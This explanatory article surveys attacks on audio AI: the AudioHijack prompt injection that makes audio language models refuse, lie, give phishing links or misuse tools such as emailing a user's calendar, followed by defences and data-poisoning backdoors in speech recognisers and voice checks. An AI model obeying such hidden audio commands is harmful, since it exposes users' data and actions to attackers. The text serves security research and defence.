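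*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) presents such an attack, called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it. The alteration is meant to make the model begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen, such as an agreement to download a file followed by the start of a tool command. Because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, a model that begins this way usually goes on to issue the command.

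The search minimises

average over u of loss(f(x′, u), r) + α · size + β · max(κ − W, 0).

Here x′ is the altered recording, u is a user's request and r is the reply the attacker wants. The computer averages over 100 sample requests because the real one is unknown. Attention is the weight the model gives to each earlier part of its input when it produces the next word, and W is the share that goes to the recording. The last term adds a penalty whenever W falls below κ. Chen and colleagues added it after noticing that in failed attacks the model's attention shifted from the recording to the user's request. On one model, recordings fitted to a single request worked with new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, while those fitted to many requests worked more than 77% of the time.

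Another difficulty is that some models round each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the waveform usually leaves the rounded value the same, so testing such changes rarely shows which ones help. During the search, AudioHijack therefore calculates its next change as though the model used a weighted mixture of entries, which does respond to tiny changes.

The attack also disguises its changes with a small filter that imitates the echoes of a room, applied to each fifth of a second of the recording, rather than with added noise as in CommanderSong. The result scored well above added noise on standard measures of audio quality. But the scores came from comparing each altered recording with an echoing version of the original, not with the original, and the researchers ran no listening test. This makes their claim that people cannot perceive the attack less well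 supported than the claims about garbled speech and songs.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with requests that were not used in the search. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the behaviour the attack was meant to cause. In three models that could use tools, unauthorised web searches succeeded 96% of the time, and a two-step attack that read the user's calendar and emailed it to the attacker succeeded 79% of the time. SpeechGPT, an older design that rounds sound to one of only 1,000 values, was the exception, with rates of 15% to 42%. All 13 models were small by current standards, with at most nine billion parameters (the internal values set in training).

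The altered section can be a small part of a long recording. In 58% of tests on the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip made the model respond that it could not hear the audio. Altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%. The 15-second alteration took under two hours to compute on two graphics processors. Carlini and colleagues had needed 32 hours for a few seconds of noise, though they had to play every attempt aloud.

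All of this requires access to the model's weights (its internal values). Many companies publish the weights of some models, and an attack prepared on a published model may work on a commercial service that uses a closely related one. Chen and colleagues tried this on one service from Microsoft and two from Mistral.

| What the hijacked model does | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
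|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers prepared the recordings using published versions of the first two models. They had no matching copy of Voxtral Small, which shares its audio component with Voxtral Mini but has a different language model, and the attack worked less well there. The percentages somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already succeeded on the local copy. They concede that the attack carries over poorly between unrelated families of models. They did not test closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

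The AudioHijack researchers supplied every recording as a file, either to a model on their own computers or through the companies' programming interfaces, and report no over-the-air test. This gap matters less than it would have for CommanderSong, because people upload recordings to audio language models but not to smart speakers. Still, the results don't show that AudioHijack would work on a smart speaker across a room, where the real echoes might disrupt the artificial ones.

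The researchers told Microsoft and Mistral about the problem before publication. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026) reports Microsoft's reply. A spokesperson thanked the researchers and pointed out that they had tested the model directly, whereas in practice models are often part of larger applications. The spokesperson added that Microsoft offers developers tools and guidance for adding protection. Mistral did not respond. Microsoft's point is fair, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of tests on complete products as a limitation. Microsoft's position also leaves each developer responsible for adding the protection.

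### Which defence answers which attack

An ultrasonic command is easiest to stop at the microphone, before the squared term turns it into speech. Manufacturers can use a microphone that picks up less ultrasound, or put a filter in front of the part that distorts. Yuan and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a device that filtered out the carrier. Manufacturers can't add this hardware to phones already sold, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a software classifier to detect speech recovered from ultrasound, and found this feasible. The distortion term (B/2)·m(t)² is one plausible clue, because ordinary speech reaches the recogniser without it. Neither defence works against a command hidden in a song, because all its energy is in the audible range.

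For adversarial audio, researchers have mostly tried altering the input or looking for signs of an attack.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 8% of the audio samples at random | Garbled speech, first method | Correct transcriptions fell from 42% to 27%, and clear speech lost 1 point |
| Delete 20% of the samples | Garbled speech, first method | Correct transcriptions fell to 7%, but clear speech lost 14 points |
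| Classifier trained on the first method | Garbled speech | Caught 99.8% from the first method and 69% from the second |
| Add noise and compare transcripts | CommanderSong | Worked on files, failed on over-the-air songs |
| Cut the sampling rate to 70% | CommanderSong | Attack success fell to 0% for files and 8% over the air |
| Distort the audio and compare the model's scores | AudioHijack | Little better than chance |
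| Warn the model in its instructions | AudioHijack | Success mostly fell by less than 7 points |
| Ask the model to review its reply | AudioHijack | Caught 28%, with 4% false alarms |
| Inspect the model's attention | AudioHijack | Caught 93%, or 69% after the attacker adapted |

Transforming the input works as a defence only if it disrupts adversarial audio more than speech. It did so with early attacks, but an attacker can search for audio that survives the transformation. The over-the-air songs resisted added noise because Yuan and colleagues had added noise while making them. Cutting the sampling rate was a much better defence, though they did not try songs designed to survive it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, resampling and filtering did little to help, probably because they left the artificial echoes in place.

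Reviewing the model's own reply also raises false alarms. If one recording in a hundred were malicious, about fourteen of every fifteen alarms would be false. The review was better at catching overtly malicious replies, but it missed nearly all cases where the hijacked model refused to help, because a refusal looks innocent.

Inspecting the model's attention was the only defence that worked well against AudioHijack. The attack depends on drawing attention away from the user's request, and this defence looks for that shift. When Chen and colleagues reduced the shift to avoid detection, the attack's success rate fell by up to 10 points, which an attacker would probably accept. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run this check, so a developer who rents the model has to rely on the provider.

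Asking the user to confirm a risky action works however the attacker hid the command, as long as the attacker can't supply the answer. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that if the confirmation is a fixed phrase, a second hidden command could speak it. They considered audio puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, but Google's recogniser solved more than two-thirds of Google's own puzzles perfectly. A beep after each command is simpler, but it does not prevent the action, and people learn to ignore it. Confirmation by tapping a screen is harder to fake because sound can't produce a tap.

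AudioHijack provides some evidence that confirmation helps. Voxtral Mini often requested confirmation from the user before sending an email, and the calendar attack succeeded on it 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models. But this was only a tendency of the model, and a hijacked model may skip the request, so here too ordinary software should request the confirmation.

Developers can also limit which tools an assistant can use. Chen and colleagues gave their models web search, file download, calendar and email at once, but summarising a recording requires none of these. If the application switched them off while the model handled a recording from an outside source, a hijacked model could not send the user's calendar to anyone. It could still give the user a phishing link or claim that the recording was empty.

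## A trigger planted in a speech-command recogniser

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can teach it a trigger of their own choosing, whereas one who hides a command in a song has to work with the model as its developer trained it. Researchers have mostly studied such backdoors in small speech-command recognisers, which sort a clip of about one second into one of a fixed list of words. They usually test on Google's Speech Commands, a public collection of recordings of many people saying words such as "yes", "no" and "stop".

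### How the model learns the hidden rule

A ten-word recogniser gives each word a probability, and the ten probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the model's internal values, θ, to reduce a loss L, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled word. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Suppose an attacker wants every clip that contains a whistle to come out as "stop". They take some clips of other words, add the whistle and change the labels to "stop". This is data poisoning. If T(x) is clip x with the trigger added, and y* is the attacker's label, training on the mixed collection amounts to

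minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean clips + Σ L(f(T(x)), y*) over the poisoned clips,

where f is the model and y is the correct word. The developer never sees two separate sums. The training program adds up the loss over all the clips, and the poisoned ones are simply examples with odd labels.

The poisoned clips contain different words from different speakers, so the whistle is the only sound they have in common. The model could memorise them one by one, but a single rule linking the whistle to "stop" fits them all. In simplified form, the model's score for "stop" becomes

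score = (evidence for the word "stop") + w · (strength of the whistle).

Raising w reduces the loss on the poisoned clips. On clean clips the strength of the whistle is close to zero, so w has little effect and accuracy on ordinary speech hardly changes. For the same reason, an attacker needs a trigger that is rare in the clean data. If many clean clips of "yes" and "left" contained a whistle, a large w would make the model classify them as "stop" too, and training would reduce w.

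In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found signs of this shortcut inside poisoned models. They plotted how a model represented 2,500 clips just before its final decision. Clean clips were grouped by word, while poisoned clips formed a separate group regardless of the word they contained. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the attack's high success rate supports the same explanation.

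### A thousand clips with rain

Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers. They had 22,384 clips of ten words and poisoned 5% of the training data, which they give as 1,000 clips, so the training set must have held about 20,000. A model that ignored the trigger would misclassify most of the poisoned clips. Learning the trigger therefore cuts training error by almost five percentage points, a large reduction for one simple rule.

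The researchers tried two kinds of neural network: a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the sound's features, and an LSTM, which processes those features in time order.

| Trigger | Attack success, convolutional | Clean accuracy, convolutional | Attack success, LSTM | Clean accuracy, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.8% | – | 92.9% |
| Rain | 99.2% | 92.2% | 97.7% | 90.8% |
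| Whistle | 99.9% | 93.0% | 99.97% | 92.4% |
| Bird call | 99.4% | 93.0% | 96.1% | 91.2% |

Clean accuracy fell most with the rain trigger on the LSTM, by about two points. A developer with no clean model for comparison would probably attribute that drop to chance or to the settings.

In these tests the trigger lasted for the whole one-second clip. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when Xin and colleagues shortened the rain sound to a tenth of a second, and also when they poisoned only 2% of the data (about 400 clips). When they turned the rain down to a tenth of its original strength, the success rate stayed above 85%.

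An attacker who uses a natural sound such as rain as the trigger doesn't need to play it, because it will eventually occur on its own. But the attacker can't control when that happens, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that common sounds make the backdoor easier to discover as well as easier to set off. If a recogniser turned every command into "stop" when it rained, users would soon complain, though the developer might well blame the noise.

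The researchers also made poisoned training clips by recording people speaking while cicadas sang in the background. They report that the success rate stayed high in real surroundings, but their account of the test omits the distance and volume.

### Sounds added to speech

Rain and whistles are audible, so *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used a 21,000 hertz tone as a trigger that people could not hear. The tone has to reach the recogniser as ultrasound, whereas in DolphinAttack the microphone turns ultrasound into ordinary speech. The device must therefore sample the sound more than 42,000 times a second. Most speech systems sample only 16,000 times a second, so the researchers converted their clips to a rate of 44,100.

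With that done, poisoning 80 clips, under 0.6% of the training data, gave the best triggers a success rate close to 100%. Five short pulses spread over the clip worked better than one continuous tone of the same total length.

The researchers then put a poisoned model into an Android app and played the tone through loudspeakers. The attack failed while someone was speaking because the tone was quieter than the voice. In silence, home-cinema speakers set off the backdoor more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away, while a laptop did so reliably only right next to the phone. An attacker could therefore make the app register a word when nobody was speaking, but could not reliably change a spoken word. A filter that removes ultrasound would stop the attack, and so does an ordinary sampling rate. When Xin and colleagues tried an ultrasonic trigger on clips with 16,000 samples a second,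 it succeeded 15% of the time on one network and 2% on the other.

An audible trigger avoids these problems, but the attacker doesn't know when someone will start speaking, and a model trained only with the trigger at the start of a clip may miss it in the middle. In 2022 Shi and colleagues presented a birdsong-like trigger, less than a second long, that works at any position. According to *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), Shi's team adjusted the sound and the model together during training and put the sound at a random position each time, so the model learned to detect it anywhere in a clip. *GDBack* (2026) reports that Shi's team also evaluated the trigger over the air, and Lan and colleagues credit it with at least partial success in physical attacks.

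Cai and colleagues asked ten people whether clips from several attacks sounded natural, and none of the clips with Shi's trigger passed. This was a harsh test, because someone searching a one-second recording for anything odd is likely to object to a chirp they would ignore in a garden.

DABA, another attack from 2022, uses music and other background sounds as triggers, according to Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Pmeta-TLA*. The attacker picks a sound likely to occur around the target, so a shop's playlist might set off the backdoor without anyone playing the sound on purpose. In tests by Cai and colleagues, DABA had the highest success rate of any attack they compared, over 99%. But it also reduced accuracy on clean audio by 0.7 to 3 points, more than most of the others, and no listener judged its clips natural.

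### Guitar effects, pitch, voice and rhythm

All the triggers above add a sound to the speech. Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022), in *Going In Style*, instead used a style as the trigger, changing how the speech itself sounds. Adding a sound to a clip x gives T(x) = x + δ, with the same δ every time, whereas applying a style gives T(x) = S(x), where S changes each clip differently.

Their attack, JingleBack, puts speech through digital versions of electric-guitar effects:

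- Pitch shifting by n semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(n/12), so ten semitones, nearly an octave, raise a 200 hertz voice to about 356 hertz.
- Distortion flattens the peaks of the waveform, as an overdriven amplifier does.
- Chorus adds a slightly delayed copy, x(t) + α · x(t − d), so that one voice sounds like several. The delays here were 8 to 15 milliseconds.
- Reverberation adds many overlapping echoes.
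- A phaser mixes the sound with a filtered version of itself, and the filter keeps moving.

The researchers combined these into six styles and had 30 people identify the words. They also tested whether the attack worked when the attacker poisoned only clips of the target word, "yes", and left their labels correct.

| Effects | Words that listeners identified | Attack effective with correct labels |
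|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| Pitch raised ten semitones | 71% | No |
| Distortion | 80% | No |
| Chorus | 89% | No |
| Pitch, distortion and chorus | 45% | Yes |
| Chorus, distortion and reverberation | 86% | No |
| Gain, high-pass filter and phaser | 86% | Yes |

When the poisoned clips had false labels and made up at most 1% of the training data, the attack with the best style succeeded 96% of the time. For some styles, poisoning one clip in a thousand was enough to raise the success rate above 50%. The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary speech fell by an average of a quarter of a percentage point.

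The effects also caused errors in unpoisoned models. The last style in the table made these models misidentify 43% to 70% of clips. Those errors could produce any word, whereas the backdoor makes the model output the word the attacker chose. But distortion evidently leaves less of the true word in the clip to counteract the trigger.

Anyone would hear that the voice sounded odd, though they might blame a cheap microphone. The researchers did not test JingleBack over the air, where it would be awkward to use because, as Lan and colleagues point out, attacks that transform speech require the attacker to have the recording beforehand. An attacker could play a whistle while someone else is speaking, but could not apply a distortion effect to that person's live voice.

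Cai and colleagues tried to make the change less conspicuous. In their pitch attack, they raised the pitch of the voice by five semitones, a perfect fourth, and inserted a short, high note at the loudest point of the word. Loud speech makes a brief note harder to hear, an effect known as masking. Raising the pitch without the note also worked, but less well. One semitone gave success rates of 5% to 38%, depending on the model, and five semitones gave 73% to 86%. People's voices differ by far more than a semitone, so the clean clips presumably contained plenty of speech at the slightly raised pitch, which made it a poor trigger.

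Their other attack uses timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. Voice-conversion software gives every poisoned clip the voice of one chosen person. Each clip sounds normal by itself, but someone who listened to hundreds might notice that many supposedly different speakers had the same voice. The researchers suggest that the attacker could use their own voice. Speaking might then be enough to set off the backdoor, with no need to process live speech, but they tested only converted recordings. They also planted three voices in one model, each linked to a different word, and reached success rates of 93% to 98% by choosing voices that were as different from one another as possible.

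Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, changed the pace of speech without changing the pitch or voice. Their program slows a word down by copying randomly chosen frames of its spectrogram, or speeds it up by merging pairs of neighbouring frames at regular intervals. A neural network then turns the spectrogram back into sound, and the program adds silence so that the clip keeps its original length.

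The rhythm attack worked with 150 to 300 poisoned clips, fewer than most of the other triggers the researchers tried. Smaller changes to the rhythm were harder for the model to learn. With 150 poisoned clips, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when the speech was stretched to double its length, but 79% of the time when it was lengthened by a fifth.

Yao and colleagues ran no listening test, so the title's claim that the attack is imperceptible is weaker than it looks. They used software to score the sound quality and to check that the speaker and the words were unchanged. The altered clips did well on all of these checks, but none of the checks measures pace. A listener would probably notice a word at half or twice its usual length, but might not suspect tampering. They also don't report whether a person could trigger the model by talking fast. Natural fast speech shortens vowels more than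 consonants, so it may not be close enough to the computer's sped-up version.

The table compares the families. The tests used different models and amounts of poison, so small differences in success mean little.

| Trigger | Success with files | Would a person notice? | Over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Close to 100% | No, except perhaps a faint click | In silence, up to 1 metre |
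| Birdsong-like sound, any position | 92–98% | Yes | At least partly |
| Rain, whistle, bird call | 96–100% | Yes, but it may seem ordinary | Yes, with cicadas |
| Music and background noise | Over 99% | Yes, but it may seem ordinary | At least partly |
| Guitar effects | Up to 96% | Yes | Not tested |
| Raised pitch and a masked note | 90–97% | Rarely (98% judged natural) | 53% at half a metre |
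| Another person's voice | 92–100% | No (all judged natural) | 80% at half a metre |
| Changed rhythm | Over 99% | Probably, but nobody asked listeners | Not tested |

Cai and colleagues attribute the pitch attack's poor result over the air to the smartphone they used for recording, which may not have captured the high note well.

### What the attacker has to control

Most of these attacks require access to a small part of the training data. Such access is plausible because developers often use public collections that strangers contribute to. But a clip of someone saying "left" labelled "stop" is easy to spot. Koffas and colleagues note that volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice, a large crowdsourced collection, compare each recording with its transcript.

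The attacker can avoid this by poisoning only clips of the target word and leaving the labels correct. The model is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the word itself is enough to predict the label. Cai and colleagues had to increase the poisoning rate from 1% to 9%, and the attack's success rate still fell to 81% for the pitch trigger and 73% for the timbre trigger.

FlowMur, the attack by Lan and colleagues, is designed for an attacker in this position, who has clips of the target word and nothing else. The attacker doesn't know what the model looks like and can't see the other words in its vocabulary. They begin by collecting recordings of unrelated words and training a substitute model on these and the target word. A computer then searches for a short sound δ that makes the substitute report the target word wherever the sound falls in a clip:

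minimise over δ: Σ L(g(x + δ at position τ + n), y*) over clips x and random positions τ.

Here g is the substitute model and n is background noise, included to make the trigger more robust in a real room. A limit on the size of δ keeps the sound quiet. This is essentially the search that produces adversarial audio, but the attacker then mixes the sound into clips of the target word so that the victim's model learns to associate the two.

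In the main test the researchers poisoned 70% of the clips of one word out of ten. If the words were equally common, that is about 1,600 clips, or 7% of the training data. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Under the same conditions a whistle succeeded 36% of the time at a fixed position and 57% at varying positions. The whistle did better only when the trigger lasted a tenth of a second, which the researchers attributed to its distinctive sound.

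The whistle's poor result seems to conflict with that of Xin and colleagues, who also tried correct labels and reported over 90% success on their convolutional network with a thousand clips of rain. A likely reason is that their rain trigger filled the whole one-second clip, while the whistle in the FlowMur comparison lasted half a second.

Lan and colleagues also showed that accuracy on ordinary speech dropped sharply as the share of poisoned target clips approached 100%, because the model ran out of clean examples of that word. At 70%, the remaining clean clips were enough for the model to learn the word.

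Twenty volunteers listened to a mixture of clean and poisoned clips. When FlowMur's trigger had a thousandth of the energy of the speech, they judged the poisoned clips clean 68% of the time, compared with 78% for untouched clips and under 20% for clips with a whistle. When the trigger was ten times as strong, they judged FlowMur's clips clean 32% of the time.

Over the air, FlowMur succeeded 83% of the time in a laboratory and 64% in a restaurant, with the loudspeaker a metre from the microphone. The restaurant was a hard setting even for ordinary commands, of which the recogniser identified only 73%. The researchers also had six people speak commands while a phone a metre away played the trigger, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for each of them. This is the most realistic test of the group, but the results of the listening test don't apply to it, because the phone played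 the trigger at about the volume of conversation and people in the room could presumably hear it.

Some attackers have more control. According to Lan and colleagues, Shi's team needed control of the whole training run and all the data, because they adjusted the trigger and the model together. A company that pays an outside service to train its model gives it this control. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter both the data and the training procedure, then spread the finished model by publishing it on a site such as Hugging Face or by breaking into a company's servers and replacing the model file. Publishing is worrying because many developers start from a downloaded model. The break-in is less convincing, since an intruder on the server could change the recogniser's output directly, and a backdoor would mainly help them keep some influence after losing access.

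None of these papers reports a planted audio trigger in use outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor can go unnoticed without dedicated detection methods such as *STEP* (2026).

### Whether a spoken phrase would work

The recognisers in these command-word experiments could recognise at most 35 words and mostly handled clips of about a second, too short for a phrase. In most tests the researchers inserted the trigger digitally. A success rate of 99% under those conditions doesn't show that the same trigger would work in a system that transcribes whole sentences spoken from across a room.

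CuckooAttack (2025) targets recognisers that transcribe full sentences, but it provides little evidence about spoken triggers. Huang and colleagues describe its triggers as natural sounds that the attacker selects for effectiveness. In *GhostWord* (2026), Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues group it with attacks that link one distinctive sound, such as ringing, to one fixed sentence.

A phrase would probably work as a trigger. The timbre and rhythm attacks show that a small model can learn a trigger made only of speech. A phrase varies more than a recorded noise, because people say it at different speeds and in different accents, so the attacker would probably need poisoned examples from many speakers. But speech recognisers learn to ignore such differences. The phrase would have to be rare, because an everyday phrase would also appear in the clean data with its correct transcript, which would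 weaken the association. People would also set off the backdoor by accident if the phrase were common.

In return, the attacker would need no loudspeaker and could use the trigger over an ordinary phone call. A spoken phrase would also survive one of the simplest defences, deleting the parts of a recording that contain no speech, which removes a ringing sound. Nafez and colleagues reproduced CuckooAttack and found that basic preprocessing of the data, which includes this kind of deletion, was effective against it.

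Developers can also check for repeated transcripts, and using a spoken phrase as the trigger would not help an attacker evade that check. If hundreds of different recordings have the same transcript, a developer can find and delete them without listening to any. GhostWord avoids the repetition by using a short noise to change only one word of each transcript, such as "denied" to "allowed". An attacker could presumably do the same with a spoken trigger.

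## A planted sound that passes a voice check

An attacker who targets a word recogniser can tie the trigger to a word the model already knows, such as "stop". A bank's voice check instead compares a caller's embedding with the one it stored at enrolment. Customers usually enrol after the developer has trained the model, so the training data doesn't contain their names or recordings, and the attacker has no label for those customers to tie the trigger to.

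This makes speaker verification harder to attack than speaker identification, in which a model picks the speaker from a fixed list of people whose voices were in its training data. A backdoor in an identification model works like one in a word recogniser, with names in place of words. Researchers have tested planted triggers on both tasks. A bank uses verification, and an attack that works on identification won't necessarily work on verification.

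### One tone for everyone

An attacker who doesn't know who the victim will be might try to link one trigger to every speaker. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this by adding the same faint tone to clips from every speaker in the training data. But training also has to keep different speakers' embeddings apart, which conflicts with linking them all to the same tone.

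In three of four tests, the model did not learn the connection, and the tone passed for at most 2.5% of newly enrolled speakers. In the fourth, the tone passed for 99.5% of them, but only because the model had come to represent everyone's voices as more alike. The equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which a developer would notice.

Replacing the tone with other triggers did not solve the problem. In *CBW* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, Li, Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pitch and voice-conversion triggers that Cai and colleagues had used successfully on word recognisers. Against a single enrolled speaker, neither trigger succeeded more than 24% of the time.

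### Twenty tones, tried in turn

Zhai and colleagues solved this by dividing the training speakers into 20 groups of similar voices. They computed an average embedding for each speaker with a ready-made model, then grouped the speakers with k-means, which puts each point with its nearest group centre. They inserted a different faint tone into 15% of each group's data. A model trained on this data learns to place each tone near one region of voices, which disturbs the distances between speakers much less than a single shared tone would.

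A customer who enrols later will probably sound like the people in one of the groups. The attacker doesn't know which, so they play all 20 tones in turn and succeed if the system accepts any of them.

The researchers used TIMIT, which has clean recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, which comes from noisy YouTube videos. They kept a tenth of the data out of training and used the speakers in it as the victims. The d-vector and x-vector are two established designs for the network.

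| Data and model | Any tone accepted, clean model | Any tone accepted, poisoned model | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, d-vector | 2.5% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| TIMIT, x-vector | 0% | 47.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | 4.0% | 52.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | 0.8% | 45.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |

The poisoning clearly worked, since the clean models almost never accepted a tone. But 20 attempts would help an attacker a lot even without a backdoor. At the clean d-vector model's 4.3% error rate on TIMIT, a random stranger passes for a given customer about 4.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, playing recordings of 20 strangers would get an attacker in 1 − 0.957²⁰ = 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 92% on VoxCeleb. The true figures would be lower, because some customers sound like so few other people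 that all 20 strangers would fail. Zhai and colleagues did not make this comparison, but an attacker allowed 20 attempts might still gain little by poisoning the data.

A limit on attempts would make the attack much less likely to succeed. If only one of the 20 tones works on each vulnerable customer, an attacker with two attempts would succeed about 6% of the time on the first model in the table. The tones also take a long time to play. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimate in *MASTERKEY* that the attack takes four minutes, assuming 40 tones of six seconds each. With 20 tones, it would take two minutes.

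Zhai and colleagues also gave the tones to the model as files. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that a trigger has to survive real-world changes to the sound and work across devices, which isn't always feasible. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grouping method did not succeed on large collections such as VoxCeleb2, whose training portion has 5,994 speakers, but gives no figures for this.

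### One voice for every account

Guo and colleagues wanted a single three-second sound that would pass for any customer. Instead of a tone, which sounds like nobody, they used a synthetic voice that sounds a little like everybody. With a model of their own they computed the average embedding cⱼ of each training speaker, then looked for the point e that minimises

average over j of | e − cⱼ |.

A speech synthesiser turns this embedding into a voice saying an ordinary sentence, such as "my voice is my password". The attacker adds recordings of this voice to each speaker's training clips, labelled with that speaker's name.

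The attack depends more on the voice than on the words. It succeeded at least 98% of the time with each of five sentences, and a model poisoned with one sentence also gave high scores to other sentences in the same voice. An attacker could therefore use that voice to say whatever the bank asks for.

One voice can match many people who don't match each other. If two customers each have a cosine score of s against the trigger, their score against each other can be as low as 2s² − 1. At s = 0.75, the threshold Guo and colleagues used, this minimum is 0.125, so the system can accept the trigger for both customers and still tell them apart.

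They took six ready-made verification models and trained them further on data in which the trigger made up 15% of each speaker's audio. Then they enrolled 310 people who were not in the training data and tried the trigger on each person.

| Model | Trigger accepted before poisoning | Trigger accepted after poisoning | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
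| VGG-M | 52% | 88% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 78% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 78% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| ECAPA | 64% | 80% | 5.6% | 9.6% |

Two of the models accepted the average voice for more than half of the targets before they were poisoned. On those models the sound works mostly as adversarial audio, and the backdoor raises the share of targets accepted by 16 to 35 percentage points. An attacker could try the sound without changing the training data.

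The 100% on D-Vector also needs a caveat, because the poisoned model may confuse speakers with one another. Guo and colleagues report a median score of about 1 between the trigger and the enrolled speakers at high poisoning rates. By the formula above, two people who each score 0.95 against the trigger must score at least 0.8 against each other, so a system with a threshold of 0.75 would accept either as the other. The equal error rate doesn't show this confusion, because researchers measure it at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the poisoned model accepts an ordinary stranger at 0.75.

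At lower poisoning rates, the results varied by model. D-Vector stopped accepting the trigger when the rate fell below 9%. ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted it for about 40% of targets at a rate of 1%, far more than before poisoning. VGG-M also stayed above 40%, but it had accepted the trigger for 52% of targets before any poisoning.

The attacker also needs many speakers in the poisoned data. When the data contained 100 speakers, the trigger passed the voice check for 201 of 921 new people. With 300 speakers it passed for 862, and with 400 it passed for all of them. This fits an earlier measurement, in which the average similarity between new speakers and their closest match in a public collection was about 0.5 when the collection had 100 speakers and over 0.7 when it had 900.

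For the over-the-air test, the researchers played the trigger through a loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone between 20 centimetres and a metre away, and fed the recordings to four poisoned models. In most cases the trigger passed the voice check for more than 80% of targets, and the pass rate did not clearly decline with distance.

Telephone calls distort sound more, since they carry only about 300 to 3,400 hertz. The researchers therefore poisoned the training data with a degraded copy of the trigger. To make it, they added noise, then removed the frequencies a call would lose and reduced the resolution. During the attack they played the clean version into a phone and let the network degrade it. They report the success rate as a consistent 80% across the six models in one place and as an average of over 60% in another. Without the degraded copy, success over the phone dropped notably.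 They fed the sound from the receiving phone to their own models rather than calling a bank, so the test included a real phone line but not the other checks a bank would make.

The trigger is also easy to detect because its embedding lies near the average of all the voices. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 2,550 clips, 50 of them poisoned, and removed every clip very close to that average. This removed all 50 poisoned clips and no clean ones, but they did not test a trigger designed to lie slightly away from the average.

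### Clicks tied to particular people

Fortier and colleagues started with identification, where the attacker can name the target. Their triggers were 50 clicks from objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice. Each click lasted 0.22 seconds and was placed at random in the recording. For each target, they chose a separate set of 250 other speakers (100 in the 50-target test), added the target's click to 20% of those speakers' recordings and relabelled the altered recordings with the target's name. The clean model identified 92.2% of ordinary recordings correctly.

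They varied the loudness of the clicks during training and then tested at three fixed levels. The success rates below are averages over all the targets in one model.

| Targets | Training clips poisoned | Click at half the energy of speech | Equal energy | Twice the energy | Accuracy on ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 85% | 90% | 93% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% | 81% | 84% | 92.0% |
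| 10 | 8.2% | 67% | 70% | 73% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 70% | 74% | 78% | 91.3% |
| 50 | 16.6% | 60% | 69% | 69% | 91.1% |

Louder clicks worked better, but halving the energy lowered the success rate by only a few points. Even the quietest setting is loud enough for a listener to hear, so the attack relies on people mistaking the click for the sound of a pen or a mouse. With 50 targets and clicks of equal energy, the best click succeeded 95% of the time and the worst 54%.

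In the 50-target test, where each target had its own click, the model classified at most 0.35% of clips with a click as the wrong target. When the researchers used the same click for 20 targets, the model classified clips as the intended target 5% of the time, the same as chance, and as one of the other 19 nearly 95% of the time. That might still be enough for a thief who only needs to pass as anyone on a list of authorised people.

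Verification was much harder to attack. The victims were not in the training data, so Fortier and colleagues paired each trigger's target with the enrolled person whose voice was most similar. The similarity within these pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. With the 20-target identification model, most triggers succeeded less than 20% of the time.

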